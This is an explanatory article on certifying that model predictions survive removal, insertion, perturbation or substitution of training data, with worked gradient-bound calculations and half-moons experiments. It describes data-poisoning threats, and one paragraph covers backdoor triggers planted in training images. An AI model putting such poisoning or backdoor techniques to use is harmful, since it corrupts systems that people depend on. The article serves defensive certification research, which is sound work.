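# Certified Prediction Stability When Training Data Is Removed, Perturbed, Relabelled or Replaced

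## What is certified, and the ways training data can change

Certified prediction stability is a proof that a machine-learning model would give the same answer to a particular input even if someone had altered part of its training data. Researchers who study attackers tampering with training data want such proofs, as do those who study what happens when people ask a company to delete their records. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2026) presents one method for both purposes. Its guarantees were tightest for deleted examples and loosest for replaced ones. That ordering could reflect how models behave, or only how the method calculates its guarantees.

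### Training, prediction and proof

A training set D is a list of N examples. Each example is a pair (x, y), where the features x are numbers describing a case and the label y is the answer the model should learn to give. For a bank's loan model, x might hold income and debts, and y would be "repaid" or "defaulted". The model is a function f(x, θ) whose output depends on the features x and on its parameters θ, a long list of numbers.

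Gradient descent finds useful values for θ by repeating one small step. The algorithm takes a batch of examples and measures the model's error on each with a loss function. It then computes the gradient of that loss, the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the error fastest, and moves θ a short way in the opposite direction:

θ(new) = θ(old) − α × (average gradient over the batch)

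The learning rate α sets the length of the step. M(D) denotes the parameters at the end of training. For a new input x, the model predicts the class to which f(x, M(D)) gives the highest score.

An example in an early batch affects every later training step, because each gradient depends on the parameters θ produced by the previous steps. One wrong label can therefore shift all the parameters and change predictions even on inputs very different from the mislabelled example. A certificate rules out such a change for one input at a time. Let T(D) be the *perturbation model*, the set of altered training datasets that the certificate must cover. A prediction on x is *certified stable* if a proof shows that f(x, M(D′)) gives the same label as f(x, M(D)) for every D′ in T(D). The *budget* n is the largest number of examples that may be altered, and the *certified radius* is the largest budget for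 which a given prediction is certified stable. Every prediction has a radius of at least zero, so only larger values are informative. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) describes learning rules that output a certified radius with each prediction.

This requirement is stricter than the usual one in statistics. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, measure stability under deletion by the average squared change in output when one randomly chosen example is removed. That average can be tiny even if deleting one particular example reverses the prediction. A certificate must hold for every permitted deletion, and the harmful example may differ for each x. Searching for a harmful change and failing to find one does not prove that none exists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same distinction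 for altered inputs, where a certificate covers every permitted change, including those that no search algorithm would find.

A stable prediction can be wrong. A classifier that always predicts "negative", regardless of its training data, is stable at every budget, and *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* (2022) uses this example to show why stability alone may not be enough. A prediction is *certified correct* if a proof shows that it matches the true label for every D′ in T(D). This requires the original prediction to be correct and the true label to be known, so the notion applies mostly to test sets. *Robustly-reliable learners* extends it to new inputs by assuming that the true labelling rule belongs to a class known in advance, an assumption that certified stability does not need.

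The guarantees in *Abstract Gradient Training* require a fixed training procedure M, with one starting value of θ, one order of the examples and one set of training settings, such as the learning rate. If a company deletes a record, reshuffles the rest and retrains, the resulting model can fall outside the guarantee.

A certification method is *sound* if it never certifies a prediction that could change, and *complete* if it certifies every stable prediction. A method can trivially be sound by certifying nothing, or complete by certifying everything. Most practical methods are sound but give up completeness to run faster, so a prediction they do not certify may still be stable.

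### Five kinds of change

In the table, S is a group of examples already in D, A is a group of arbitrary new examples, and # denotes the number of examples in a group.

| Kind of change | Altered dataset D′ | Size of D′ |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | D \ S, with #S ≤ n | N − #S |
| Insertion | D ∪ A, with #A ≤ n | N + #A |
| Feature perturbation | up to n pairs (x, y) become (x̃, y), with each feature of x̃ within ε of its old value | N |
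| Label perturbation | up to n pairs (x, y) become (x, ỹ), with ỹ within ν of y, or flipped to another class | N |
| Substitution | (D \ S) ∪ A, with #S = #A ≤ n | N |

**Removal** is the change that follows a deletion request. European data protection law gives people a "right to be forgotten", and a firm that expects up to n requests may want to know which of its model's predictions would stay the same after them. *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) gives a similar reason why add-or-remove comparisons are popular in privacy research: they match what happens when a person opts out of training.

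Spam in scraped data is a case of **insertion**. Hanneke and colleagues imagine a language model trained on conversations in shopping forums, and a marketing campaign that tries to make the model associate its product with a good experience. If the campaign posts more messages, its text is added to the genuine text and replaces none of it. An insertion certificate on a clean dataset protects against spam added later. If D already contains the spam, the clean dataset is D with some examples removed, so only a removal certificate can show that the spam did not decide the prediction. For the other three kinds of change, the direction makes no difference.

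Adding a faint pattern to a few training images without changing their labels is an example of **feature perturbation**. If ε is small, the pattern can be imperceptible. The attacker usually wants to create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until the same pattern, called the trigger, appears in an input. Certified stability for x covers only the changes to the training data, but a backdoor attacker also alters x when the model is in use. *Abstract Gradient Training* addresses backdoors by requiring the guarantee to hold for every permitted version of the input as well.

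**Label perturbation** can happen without an attacker, as when a careless annotator marks some abnormal scans as normal or a sensor records steering angles with an error of up to ν. *Abstract Gradient Training* combines feature and label changes in one bounded model, where ε limits the feature changes and ν limits the label changes. Setting either limit to zero leaves only the other kind of perturbation.

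**Substitution** lets an attacker replace some training records with any others. For example, a loan applicant could overwrite n rows of the bank's training file with records unrelated to the originals.

### Which kinds contain which

If, at the same budget, one perturbation model permits every dataset that a second permits, then any prediction that is stable under the first is also stable under the second, and a certificate for the first also holds for the second. This is true for any trained model and any training algorithm.

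Feature and label perturbation are both special cases of substitution, provided the permitted replacements for (x, y) include (x̃, y) and (x, ỹ). Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, restrict replacements to a bounded region, but the region can be large enough to contain every possible input.

*Abstract Gradient Training* describes substitution as a generalisation of removal, but its formula requires as many new examples as old ones. Substitution therefore keeps a dataset of N examples at size N, so neither removal nor insertion is literally a special case of it. Definitions vary even within one research group. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) let their strongest attacker add or remove up to n examples, which does change the size.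 In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) define the attacker who replaces examples separately from the one who adds or removes them. They judge the two almost equally powerful, since the only limitation on the attacker who replaces examples is that the dataset's size must stay fixed.

A common way to narrow the gap is to imitate removal by replacing the example with a null value, as *A Bias-Accuracy-Privacy Trilemma for Statistical Estimation* (2023) points out. In gradient descent the imitation is close but inexact. If one of the b examples in a batch is replaced with a null example whose gradient is zero, the sum of the other gradients is divided by b, whereas removal would divide it by b − 1. The step is therefore (b − 1)/b times as long as it would be after removal, which is 1% shorter for a batch of 100. An exact imitation would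 need a replacement whose gradient equals the average of the others at every training step, and in general no single example has that property.

Conversely, *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) treats any distortion of an example as a removal followed by an insertion, so a certificate for n removals combined with n insertions also covers n substitutions. Such a certificate is valid but may be weaker than necessary. In differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's record can affect what a program releases, *Beyond Membership* (2025) finds that a replacement guarantee derived from the add-or-remove guarantee is markedly looser than one calculated directly for the training algorithm in use.

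So, by definition, no prediction can withstand more substitutions than feature perturbations or label perturbations. The definitions do not determine whether a prediction can withstand more removals than label perturbations or substitutions.

### Why not check every dataset?

With N = 3,000 and n = 1, there are 3,000 datasets with one example removed and, if there are two classes, 3,000 with one label flipped. If features are real numbers, there are infinitely many datasets with one example's features shifted, one example replaced or one example inserted. Since removals and flips produce equally many datasets, the number of possible datasets cannot explain why one should be easier to certify than the other.

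Brute force works for both at this budget. If one training run takes a second, 3,000 runs take 50 minutes. But removing every possible pair of examples would take 4,498,500 runs, or 52 days, and removing every possible set of three would take about 4.5 billion runs, or 142 years. For sets of ten, the number of runs is roughly 1.6 × 10²⁸. Economists faced the same problem when they asked whether a handful of observations had determined a study's findings. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) considers re-running the analysis on every subset that leaves out a small share of the data, and proposes a computable metric instead.

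Better search helps only a little. *Exact Certification* encodes all of training as a single optimisation problem and is the first sound and complete method for gradient-trained models. Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues tested it on a linear model with 100 training points and an hour of computing, and could prove that they had found the worst case only for five or fewer flipped labels. They put the practical limit of exhaustive search at about four.

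### Real sensitivity and slack

Faster methods work with parameters instead of datasets. The *reachable set* contains all the parameter values that training could produce from some dataset in the perturbation model. This set is usually too complicated to compute exactly, so *Abstract Gradient Training* computes a larger, simpler set that is guaranteed to contain it. If every θ in this enclosure gives x the same label, the prediction is certified stable. In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) state that soundness here means any bound that holds over the enclosure also holds for every model that training could have produced.

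The usual enclosure is an *interval bound*, which gives each parameter a separate lower and upper limit. It can be too loose to certify a stable prediction. Suppose training can end only with weights (0, 1) or (1, 0), and the model answers "yes" when the two weights sum to more than 0.5. Both sums are 1, so "yes" is stable. But the interval for each weight is [0, 1], and the box formed by these intervals includes (0, 0), where the answer is "no". No permitted dataset produces those weights, but a method that uses only the box cannot rule them out, so it cannot certify the prediction. *Slack* is the part of a bound that comes from this kind of approximation and that no permitted dataset attains.

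Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues computed limits on the ten parameters of a model trained on 128 examples, any one of which might have a flipped label. The limits had a total width of 339.7 with the fast interval method and 15.3 with exact optimisation. The researchers then trained on all 128 possible flips and found that each exact limit is reached by some flip. The parameters can therefore move as far as the exact limits allow, and about 95% of the fast method's width is slack.

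Sensitivity can also be real and large. *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) describes a prominent microcredit trial of over 16,500 households in which leaving out 15 of them reverses the sign of the result and makes it statistically significant. No better method could certify the original conclusion against 15 removals, because removing those 15 households changes it.

Finding an altered dataset that changes the prediction distinguishes real fragility from a loose bound. In *Exact Certification*, any altered dataset that the solver finds is a working attack, so the worst case is at least that bad, and any bound that it proves limits how bad the worst case can be. The gap between the two shrinks as the attack gets stronger or the bound tighter. A bound alone is poor evidence of fragility. In all the paper's experiments, earlier incomplete methods had a certified accuracy of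 0%, meaning that they could not certify any test prediction as correct, and Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues attribute this to the small datasets.

Comparisons between kinds of change need the same caution. A method may certify fewer predictions against label flips than against removals because flips damage the model more, or because the method approximates flips more crudely.

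## Bounding a gradient step under each kind of change

Abstract Gradient Training recalculates its interval bound on the parameters after every batch. Ordinary gradient descent subtracts the average gradient from each parameter. This method instead subtracts the largest average gradient that the permitted changes could produce from the parameter's lower limit, and the smallest from its upper limit, so the limits move apart. Removal, label flips and substitution differ mostly in the formulas for those two averages, which are short enough to compare by hand.

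### One batch at a time

Training starts from known parameters, so at first the two limits of every parameter coincide. Each batch then requires three calculations:

1. Find a lower and an upper limit for every entry of each example's gradient, valid for all parameters within the current limits.
2. Combine these into a lower limit L and an upper limit U for each entry of the batch's average gradient, by a rule that depends on the perturbation model.
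3. Update the limits of each parameter, using the learning rate α:

lower(new) = lower(old) − α × U

upper(new) = upper(old) − α × L

The new lower limit uses the gradient's upper limit, and the new upper limit uses its lower limit, because subtracting a larger gradient leaves a smaller parameter. Suppose a weight lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the average gradient lies between −0.1 and 0.3, and α is 0.5. The new limits are 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75 and 1.1 + 0.05 = 1.15.

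Sosnin and colleagues (2024) prove by induction that these limits stay valid. The initial limits contain the only possible starting parameters. If the limits contain every reachable parameter before a batch, then the gradient limits cover every gradient that could occur, L and U cover every possible average, and the updated limits cover every possible result. After the last batch, the method computes the range of each class's score over all parameters within the final limits. If the lowest score of the predicted class exceeds the highest score of every other class, the prediction is certified stable.

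The proof relies on the fixed starting parameters, data order and training settings described earlier. With a fixed order, a deleted example leaves a gap in its batch that later examples do not move up to fill. If the starting parameters are uncertain, training can begin with different lower and upper limits on them. If the order is uncertain, the 2024 paper suggests taking the largest and smallest gradients over the whole dataset instead of over each batch. Sosnin and colleagues warn that relaxing the assumptions requires more computation and gives looser guarantees.

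### The range of one example's gradient

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. To add two intervals, it adds their lower limits together and their upper limits together. To multiply them, it computes all four products of their limits and keeps the smallest and the largest as the new limits.

Logistic regression, a simple model for two classes, illustrates the procedure. With one feature x and one weight w, the model's probability for class 1 is p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)). Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to w is x(p − y), where y is 0 or 1. For an example with x = 1 and y = 0, the gradient equals p. If w lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the gradient therefore lies between 0.711 and 0.750.

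If the example itself may change, its features or label also become intervals. Allowing x to move by up to 0.1 in either direction widens p's range to 0.692–0.770. Multiplying by x, which now lies between 0.9 and 1.1, gives a gradient between 0.623 and 0.847. If the label may flip instead, y becomes the interval from 0 to 1 and the gradient lies between −0.289 and 0.750. The gradient's range grows from 0.04 wide when only the weight is uncertain to about 0.22 with the feature change and 1.04 with the flip.

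The feature enters this calculation twice, first in computing p and then as a multiplier, whereas the label enters only once. In regression, where both can change by small amounts, label changes therefore have less effect than feature changes. Sosnin et al. (2024) report this difference when ε = ν, particularly in deep networks. In classification, label changes usually have the larger effect because flipping a class moves y across its entire range.

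Bounding a neural network's gradient takes the same arithmetic, applied layer by layer. On the forward pass, each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). Applying these operations to intervals gives a range for the model's output. The backward pass starts from the range of p − y and works back through the layers by the chain rule. At each ReLU, it multiplies the range by 1 if the unit's input is certainly positive, by 0 if it is certainly negative, and by the interval [0, 1] if it could be either.

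The ranges get looser when there are more than two classes. The label is a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and if the label might be flipped, every entry becomes the interval from 0 to 1. These intervals include lists with several 1s or none, which no flip can produce. Sosnin and colleagues report weaker guarantees for such problems than for regression or two-class classification.

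Interval versions of matrix operations require at most four times as much computation as the ordinary ones. The 2024 paper reports that training typically takes less than twice as long, although the slowdown ranges from about 1.3 to 9.6 times across its four timed tasks. It also describes a forward pass that requires more computation and adapts CROWN, an existing algorithm that tracks linear bounds through the network instead of intervals. CROWN's bounds tend to be tighter than interval bounds for deep networks but can be looser for shallow ones, so the experiments compute both and keep the tighter bound for each value.

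### Combining the gradients

The upper limit on one entry of example i's gradient is uᵢ when the example is unaltered and only the parameters are uncertain, and ũᵢ when the example may also change within the permitted amounts. A batch has b examples.

The rules in Abstract Gradient Training use the budget n, the maximum number of examples that can change. Assuming that every example takes its worst permitted value would also give a valid bound, but a looser one.

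Under removal, deleting the n smallest gradients makes the average as large as possible, so the upper limit is the average of the b − n largest uᵢ. The ranking must use signed values, as in the proof by Sosnin and colleagues, although their main text describes sorting by magnitude. For example, if the gradients are −0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and n is 1, deleting −0.5 raises the average to 0.1. The two entries largest in magnitude average −0.2, so ranking by magnitude would give an upper limit below an average that deletion can produce.

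Under substitution, the rule replaces the n smallest members with n new ones, each with a gradient of at most κ if training uses clipping. Feature and label perturbation keep all b examples. Changing example i can raise its upper limit by ũᵢ − uᵢ, and the rule adds the n largest of these increases to the total.

In the table, S is the sum of the b − n largest uᵢ, A is the sum of all b values uᵢ, and R is the sum of the n largest increases ũᵢ − uᵢ.

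| Kind of change | Upper limit on the average gradient |
|---|---|
| Removal | S / (b − n) |
| Insertion | (A + nκ) / (b + n) |
| Feature or label perturbation | (A + R) / b |
| Substitution | (S + nκ) / b |

The lower limits are computed the same way, but with the smallest lower limits in place of the largest upper limits and −κ in place of κ. The removal rule applies only when n is smaller than b, since otherwise removal could empty the batch.

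The insertion row is a special case of a formula in *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (Wicker, Sosnin and colleagues, 2024), which allows up to r removals and up to a additions in the same batch. The upper limit is the sum of the b − r largest uᵢ plus aκ, all divided by b − r + a. Setting a to zero gives removal, setting r to zero gives insertion, and setting both to n gives substitution.

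### Why arbitrary new data requires clipping

In logistic regression, the gradient x(p − y) grows with x. An attacker who can insert any example can pick one with a label that the model gets wrong and as large an x as they like. That single example can move the average gradient arbitrarily far, so the change has no upper bound.

Clipping restores a bound by forcing every entry of each example's gradient to lie between −κ and κ. Then n new examples, however extreme, can raise or lower each entry of the gradient sum by at most nκ. Removal does not need clipping because it adds no unknown examples. Feature and label perturbation do not need it either, because each altered example stays close to a known one or changes only its label.

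Clipping changes the training algorithm, so the certificate applies only to a model trained with the same κ. This method clips each entry of the gradient separately, whereas the clipping common in differentially private training shrinks the whole gradient if its length exceeds a limit. With a limit of 1, shrinking turns the gradient (3, 4) into (0.6, 0.8), which has the same direction, but clipping each entry gives (1, 1), which does not. Wicker and colleagues chose to clip each entry because this is easier to handle with interval arithmetic. Each clipped entry depends only on its own old value, whereas shrinking the whole gradient makes every entry depend on all the others.

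### Where slack enters

The rules select the worst examples separately for each parameter. For example, if n is 1 and a batch has two examples with gradients (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6), deleting either example leaves the other's gradient. But the upper limit for both entries is 0.6, so the method also allows (0.6, 0.6), which no deletion can produce. A model with thousands of parameters allows far more of these combinations.

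The rules also allow a separate set of n altered examples in each batch. Suppose that 3,000 examples form 30 batches of 100, and n is 1. The limits then cover one altered example in every batch, or 30 in total, and a different one in each batch on the next pass through the data. The certificate for the whole dataset still has a budget of only one, because an attacker with a budget of two could put both changes in the same batch. Sosnin and colleagues mention a weaker, probabilistic guarantee for attackers who do not know the data order and whose changes land evenly across batches.

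The update itself also loosens the bounds. Subtracting the two formulas in step 3 shows that the width of each parameter's interval grows by α × (U − L) at every step, so the intervals can never shrink. Real training often brings different possible parameter values closer together. Suppose the loss is (θ − c)²/2, whose gradient is θ − c. One step multiplies the distance between two possible values of θ by 1 − α, because the larger value has the larger gradient and so has more subtracted from it. Interval arithmetic treats θ and its gradient as independent and pairs the largest θ with the smallest gradient, which multiplies the distance by 1 + α.

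This difference accumulates over the steps. If α is 0.1 and altered data make c uncertain by an amount d at every step, then after ten steps the reachable values of θ span at most 0.65d, while the interval is 1.59d wide. In this simple case, slack inflates the bounds for every kind of change by the same factor, so it preserves their order but widens the absolute gaps between them. Sosnin and colleagues found that meaningful guarantees often need larger batches, which dilute the n altered examples, or fewer passes through the data.

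### Removal lies inside substitution

Suppose that both training runs use the same clipping. No uᵢ then exceeds κ, and neither does S/(b − n), which is an average of them. The substitution limit can be split into two parts:

(S + nκ)/b = ((b − n)/b) × S/(b − n) + (n/b) × κ

The right-hand side is a weighted average of S/(b − n) and κ, so it is at least as large as the smaller of the two. The substitution limit is therefore at least S/(b − n), the removal limit. The same argument with the signs reversed shows that the lower limit for substitution is no higher than the lower limit for removal. For a single step from the same parameters, the removal interval therefore lies inside the substitution interval. Sosnin and colleagues use this inequality in proving that their substitution rule is sound.

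It extends to the whole of training. Both runs start with the same parameters. If the removal run's parameter intervals lie inside the substitution run's before some batch, then its gradient ranges also lie inside, because interval arithmetic never gives a wider answer for narrower inputs. Its value of S can therefore be no larger, and the inequality above does the rest. By induction, the containment holds at every step and in the final model. It also holds for the ranges of the scores, so any prediction that the interval method certifies against n substitutions is certified against n removals too. (CROWN chooses its lines according to the intervals it receives, so the proof does not automatically cover it.)

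A certificate against substitutions from Abstract Gradient Training with clipping also covers deletions, because its parameter limits are wide enough to contain every model that training could produce after a deletion. The definitions alone do not guarantee this. Wicker and colleagues expected removal to give tighter bounds for a different reason, which was that fewer altered datasets need covering. That reason fits their comparison, where the larger set of altered datasets also includes pure deletions, but it would not have settled the comparison with substitution at a fixed dataset size.

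The bounds for feature and label perturbation also lie inside those for substitution. Whichever n examples change, the upper limits of the other b − n sum to at most S, and clipping limits each changed example to at most κ. The total is therefore at most S + nκ, and both rules divide by b. The bounds for insertion do too, because their upper limit averages the same b numbers as substitution together with the n smallest uᵢ, which cannot raise the average.

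No such proof exists for removal against perturbation, because either bound can be wider. If ε is zero, perturbing features changes nothing, while deleting an example usually changes the average. Larger perturbations can reverse the order, as a small batch shows.

### Ten examples

A logistic regression with several features might have one weight whose feature x equals 1 for all ten examples in a batch. The other features differ between examples, so the model gives the examples different probabilities.

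| Number of examples | True label y | Probability p | Gradient x(p − y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The model classifies all ten examples correctly but is less confident about the last one. Their gradients sum to 0.2, so the average is 0.02. Let n = 1 and κ = 1, and suppose this is the first training step, so the weights are exact.

Deleting an example with gradient −0.1 gives the largest average, 0.3/9 = 0.033. Deleting the one with gradient 0.3 gives the smallest, −0.1/9 = −0.011, so the removal interval is 0.044 wide.

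Flipping a label from 1 to 0 changes that example's gradient from −0.1 to 0.9, which raises the sum by 1, and flipping one from 0 to 1 lowers the sum by 1. The average can therefore lie anywhere from −0.08 to 0.12, an interval of width 0.20.

For substitution, an attacker can replace a gradient of −0.1 with 1 or a gradient of 0.3 with −1. The first replacement gives an average of 1.3/10 = 0.13 and the second gives −1.1/10 = −0.11, so the width is 0.24.

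For feature perturbation, we assume that moving the features by ε changes p by at most ε. This holds whenever the weights' absolute values sum to at most 4, because the slope of the logistic curve is at most 1/4. At ε = 0.01, the least confident example's gradient can change the most in both directions. It can rise from 0.3 to 1.01 × 0.31 = 0.3131 or fall to 0.99 × 0.29 = 0.2871. Dividing the difference by 10 gives a width of 0.0026.

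| Kind of change | Smallest average | Largest average | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature perturbation, ε = 0.01 | 0.0187 | 0.0213 | 0.0026 |
| Removal | −0.011 | 0.033 | 0.044 |
| Insertion | −0.073 | 0.109 | 0.18 |
| Label flip | −0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Substitution | −0.11 | 0.13 | 0.24 |

A label flip thus moves this gradient about 4.5 times as far as a removal. None of that gap is slack, because an actual deletion produces each removal limit and an actual flip produces each label limit. An attacker can reach the substitution limits by choosing an example with an x large enough that clipping cuts its gradient to 1 or −1. Only the feature limits may be unreachable, since they require x and p to reach their extremes together. Slack in this batch would come from the model's other weights and from later steps.

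The width for feature perturbation exceeds the width for removal once ε is large enough. Above ε = 0.1, the examples with gradient −0.1 can fall further than the one with gradient 0.3, and the width for feature perturbation becomes (2.4ε + 2ε²)/10. It reaches 0.044, the width for removal, near ε = 0.16. Whether removal is easier or harder to certify than feature perturbation therefore depends on ε.

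The substitution result depends just as heavily on κ. Its width here is (0.4 + 2κ)/10 when κ is at least 0.3, so raising κ to 5 would increase it from 0.24 to 1.04 without affecting removal. Lowering κ to 0.1 would cut the largest gradient to 0.1 and give a substitution width of 0.04. That is narrower than the 0.044 for removal without clipping, but wider than the 0.022 for removal with the same clipping. Comparing a clipped run with an unclipped one can therefore reverse the order that the proof establishes.

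### Why a flip usually costs more than a deletion

Deleting an example takes its gradient x(p − y) out of the sum. If the model fits the example well, p is close to y and little disappears. The average also changes because the batch has one fewer member. Altogether, deleting example i changes the average by

(old average − gradient of i) / (b − 1)

which is small when the example's gradient resembles the others. Flipping the label changes the sum by the whole of x, regardless of how well the model fitted the example before.

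Training usually widens this difference. Suppose the model starts with all weights at zero, so that every p is 0.5 and each of the ten examples has a gradient of 0.5 or −0.5. The removal interval is then 1/9 ≈ 0.11 wide, and the label-flip interval is 0.20 wide. If the model later fits every example to within 0.01, the removal interval shrinks to 0.02/9 ≈ 0.0022, but the label-flip interval is still 0.20, which is 90 times as wide.

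Badly fitted examples can make the removal interval wider than the interval for a label flip. Suppose the batch contains one example with y = 0 and p = 0.95 and another with y = 1 and p = 0.05, perhaps because an annotator swapped their labels. Their gradients are 0.95 and −0.95, so the removal interval is at least 1.9/9 = 0.211 wide, slightly more than the 0.20 for a flip. With ten examples and x = 1, this happens only when the largest and smallest gradients differ by more than 1.8 out of a possible 2, which requires the model to be confidently wrong about examples of both classes.

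## The half-moons experiment and its explanation

The calculation above, with a batch of ten examples, covered one weight in one training step. Sosnin and colleagues compared removal, feature perturbation, label perturbation and substitution over a whole training run, and the certificates were tightest for removal and loosest for substitution. They used half-moons, a synthetic dataset whose points form two interlocking crescents in a plane, one for each class, that no straight line can separate.

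### Four kinds of change, one model

The dataset has 3,000 points and the model is a logistic regression. Its features are the coordinates x₁ and x₂ and all their products up to degree three, such as x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂³, so that its decision boundary can curve. These nine features and a constant term give the model ten parameters.

Training took ten steps, each using all 3,000 points. The learning rate started at 3.0 and fell below 0.5 by the last step, and clipping kept every gradient entry between −0.5 and 0.5. The paper lists a single clipping value for the comparison, which suggests that all four runs used it. If so, the proof that removal bounds lie inside substitution bounds applies here.

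For each kind of change and for several budgets n, Sosnin and colleagues coloured the part of the plane where interval bounds could not certify the prediction as stable. The coloured regions surround the model's decision boundary. A point in a coloured region may still have a stable prediction.

The size of a region depends on the scores and features at each point as well as the widths of the parameter intervals. Suppose each of the ten parameters can lie up to r above or below its trained value. The score at a point can then move by up to r times the sum of the absolute values of its features, counting the constant as 1, which gives r at (0, 0), 10r at (1, 1) and 15r at (2, 0). A prediction is certified when its score is further from zero than this amount. Doubling r therefore need not double the coloured area, so the picture shows the order of the four kinds of change but not how many times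 looser the bounds are for one than for another.

### Feature perturbation has no fixed place

Sosnin and colleagues do not state ε or ν for this comparison in the text, the caption or the table of settings. The missing ν hardly matters, since with two classes a label can only be flipped, but the uncertified region for feature perturbations depends heavily on ε. If ε is close to zero, this region shrinks almost to the decision boundary, whereas deleting points still changes the model. As ε grows, the region can expand until it approaches the one for substitution.

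It is also unclear whether ε limits the two coordinates or each of the nine features. Moving x₁ from 2 to 2.01 changes x₁³ by about 0.12, twelve times as much as x₁. If ε limits each feature separately, x₁ could rise while x₁³ falls, which is impossible when moving a point in the plane.

The result of an earlier half-moons experiment depends on ε in the same way. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units and found that five flipped labels gave bounds about as wide as those from 200 perturbed inputs. This 40-to-1 ratio holds only for the ε they used. In the ten-example batch, a flip has 40 times the effect of a feature perturbation when ε is about 0.02, and 20 times when ε is about 0.04.

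Feature perturbation can be easier to certify than removal. On a dataset of household electricity use, the same researchers obtained a meaningful limit on the model's error when an attacker could shift all 10,000 examples in every batch (n = 10,000). No removal certificate exists at that budget, because deleting every example in a batch leaves nothing to train on.

### Testing the explanation

Sosnin and colleagues attribute the tight bounds for removal to its formula, which uses only the gradient bounds already computed for the batch. They say the bounds for feature and label perturbation must allow for the worst possible modification, which "necessarily admits more over-approximation". But if a real flip or replacement moves the parameters as far as the bounds allow, the wide bounds reflect actual sensitivity to the data rather than over-approximation.

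Suppose all weights start at zero, so that p = 0.5 for every example in the first training step, and consider the prediction at (1, 1), where all ten features equal 1. To lower the score there, an attacker must raise the sum of the ten average gradients. Under substitution, the attacker can add a point at (1, 1) labelled 0. Each of its ten gradient entries is 1 × (0.5 − 0) = 0.5, the clipping limit. Because one real example can reach this limit for all ten parameters at once, this part of the substitution bound is tight.

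The remaining slack in this step comes from choosing separately for each parameter which old example leaves the batch, as the removal formula also does. Suppose the ten gradient entries of the most useful example to delete sum to −3, while taking the smallest entry for each parameter from different examples gives −4. Suppose also that the batch's ten average gradients sum to zero, so the change in batch size can be ignored. At p = 0.5, flipping a label reverses the sign of every entry in the example's gradient, so a flip has twice the effect of a deletion. A substitution has the effect of a deletion plus 10 × 0.5 = 5 from the new example.

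| Kind of change (n = 1) | Largest real increase in the gradient sum | Increase allowed by the bound | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Label flip | 6 | 8 | 2 |
| Substitution | 8 | 9 | 1 |

The substitution bound is more than twice the removal bound but has the same slack. The two would have equal slack with other numbers too, because substitution adds 5 to both the real effect and the bound. All the extra width of substitution in this step is therefore real sensitivity. Label flips have more slack than removal, as the explanation predicts, but their real effect is larger in the same proportion.

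Clipping also narrows the gap between the bounds for label flips and substitutions, and can close it for the constant term, although Sosnin and colleagues call the substitution bounds strictly looser. Flipping the label of a correctly classified example produces a gradient of at least 0.5 in size for the constant term, which clipping cuts to 0.5. The gradient from an arbitrary new example is also limited to 0.5, so the two bounds can be equal. They differ for small features. If a feature equals 0.2, y is 1 and p is 0.9, flipping the label raises the gradient by 0.20, while replacing the example can raise it by 0.52.

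From the second step on, the intervals also accumulate slack under all four kinds of change. The coloured regions come from the tenth step, so they reflect both real sensitivity and accumulated slack, and it is impossible to distinguish the two from the picture alone.

Retraining could show how much of the coloured region is truly unstable. With a budget of one, deleting each point in turn takes 3,000 runs of ten steps, and flipping each label takes another 3,000. No method could certify a prediction where at least one retrained model disagrees with the original. The rest of the coloured region would be due to looseness in the bounds. For larger budgets, a search for harmful changes would find only part of the truly unstable region.

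### One flipped label among 128

Sosnin and colleagues ran this kind of check for label flips on a smaller half-moons dataset of 128 points. The model was a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss is zero on examples it gets right by a sufficient margin. It had the same cubic features and ten parameters. They trained it for 14 steps in batches of 64, and the attacker could flip one label.

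Sosnin and colleagues retrained on every flipped dataset and also computed limits with five methods. One was the interval method. The other four express training as an optimisation problem and look for the smallest and largest value each parameter can reach. The exact version keeps every yes-or-no decision, such as whether a label is flipped, and every product of two unknowns. The three looser versions allow fractional decisions, such as half a flip, replace the products with linear limits, or do both.

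Each optimisation method can treat all 14 steps as one problem or divide them into shorter windows. With shorter windows, it carries only the interval for each parameter from one window to the next. The table gives the total width of the ten intervals.

| Steps per window | Intervals | Fractional decisions, linear limits | Fractional decisions, true products | Yes-or-no decisions, linear limits | Exact |
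|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 339.7 | 311.3 | 296.4 | 207.5 | 198.5 |
| 3 | – | 275.4 | 244.8 | 78.2 | 79.0 |
| 5 | – | 243.7 | 233.5 | 55.8 | 52.2 |
| 7 | – | 228.5 | 220.7 | 65.5 | 65.1 |
| 14 | – | 207.7 | 201.9 | 16.6 | 15.3 |

Each exact limit over the full run is attained by some flip. These limits are 22 times narrower than the interval limits, but they took 3,240 seconds to compute, compared with 2.2 seconds for the interval limits.

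The table also shows that most of the slack in the interval limits comes from information the method discards between steps, namely how the parameters move together and which label the attacker flipped. Solving every step exactly, but returning to intervals after each one, reduces the width only to 198.5. With a one-step window, the attacker can in effect flip a different label at each step. Fractional decisions widen the limits for a similar reason. They leave the width above 200 even over the full run, whereas approximating the products adds only 1.3 to the exact result.

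Seven-step windows gave looser bounds than five-step windows in both of the tighter methods, although longer windows should give tighter bounds. The likely reason is that the solver had only one hour per problem and then returned whatever bound it had proved. The full run avoids some of this difficulty because it starts from known parameters, while every later window starts from wide intervals.

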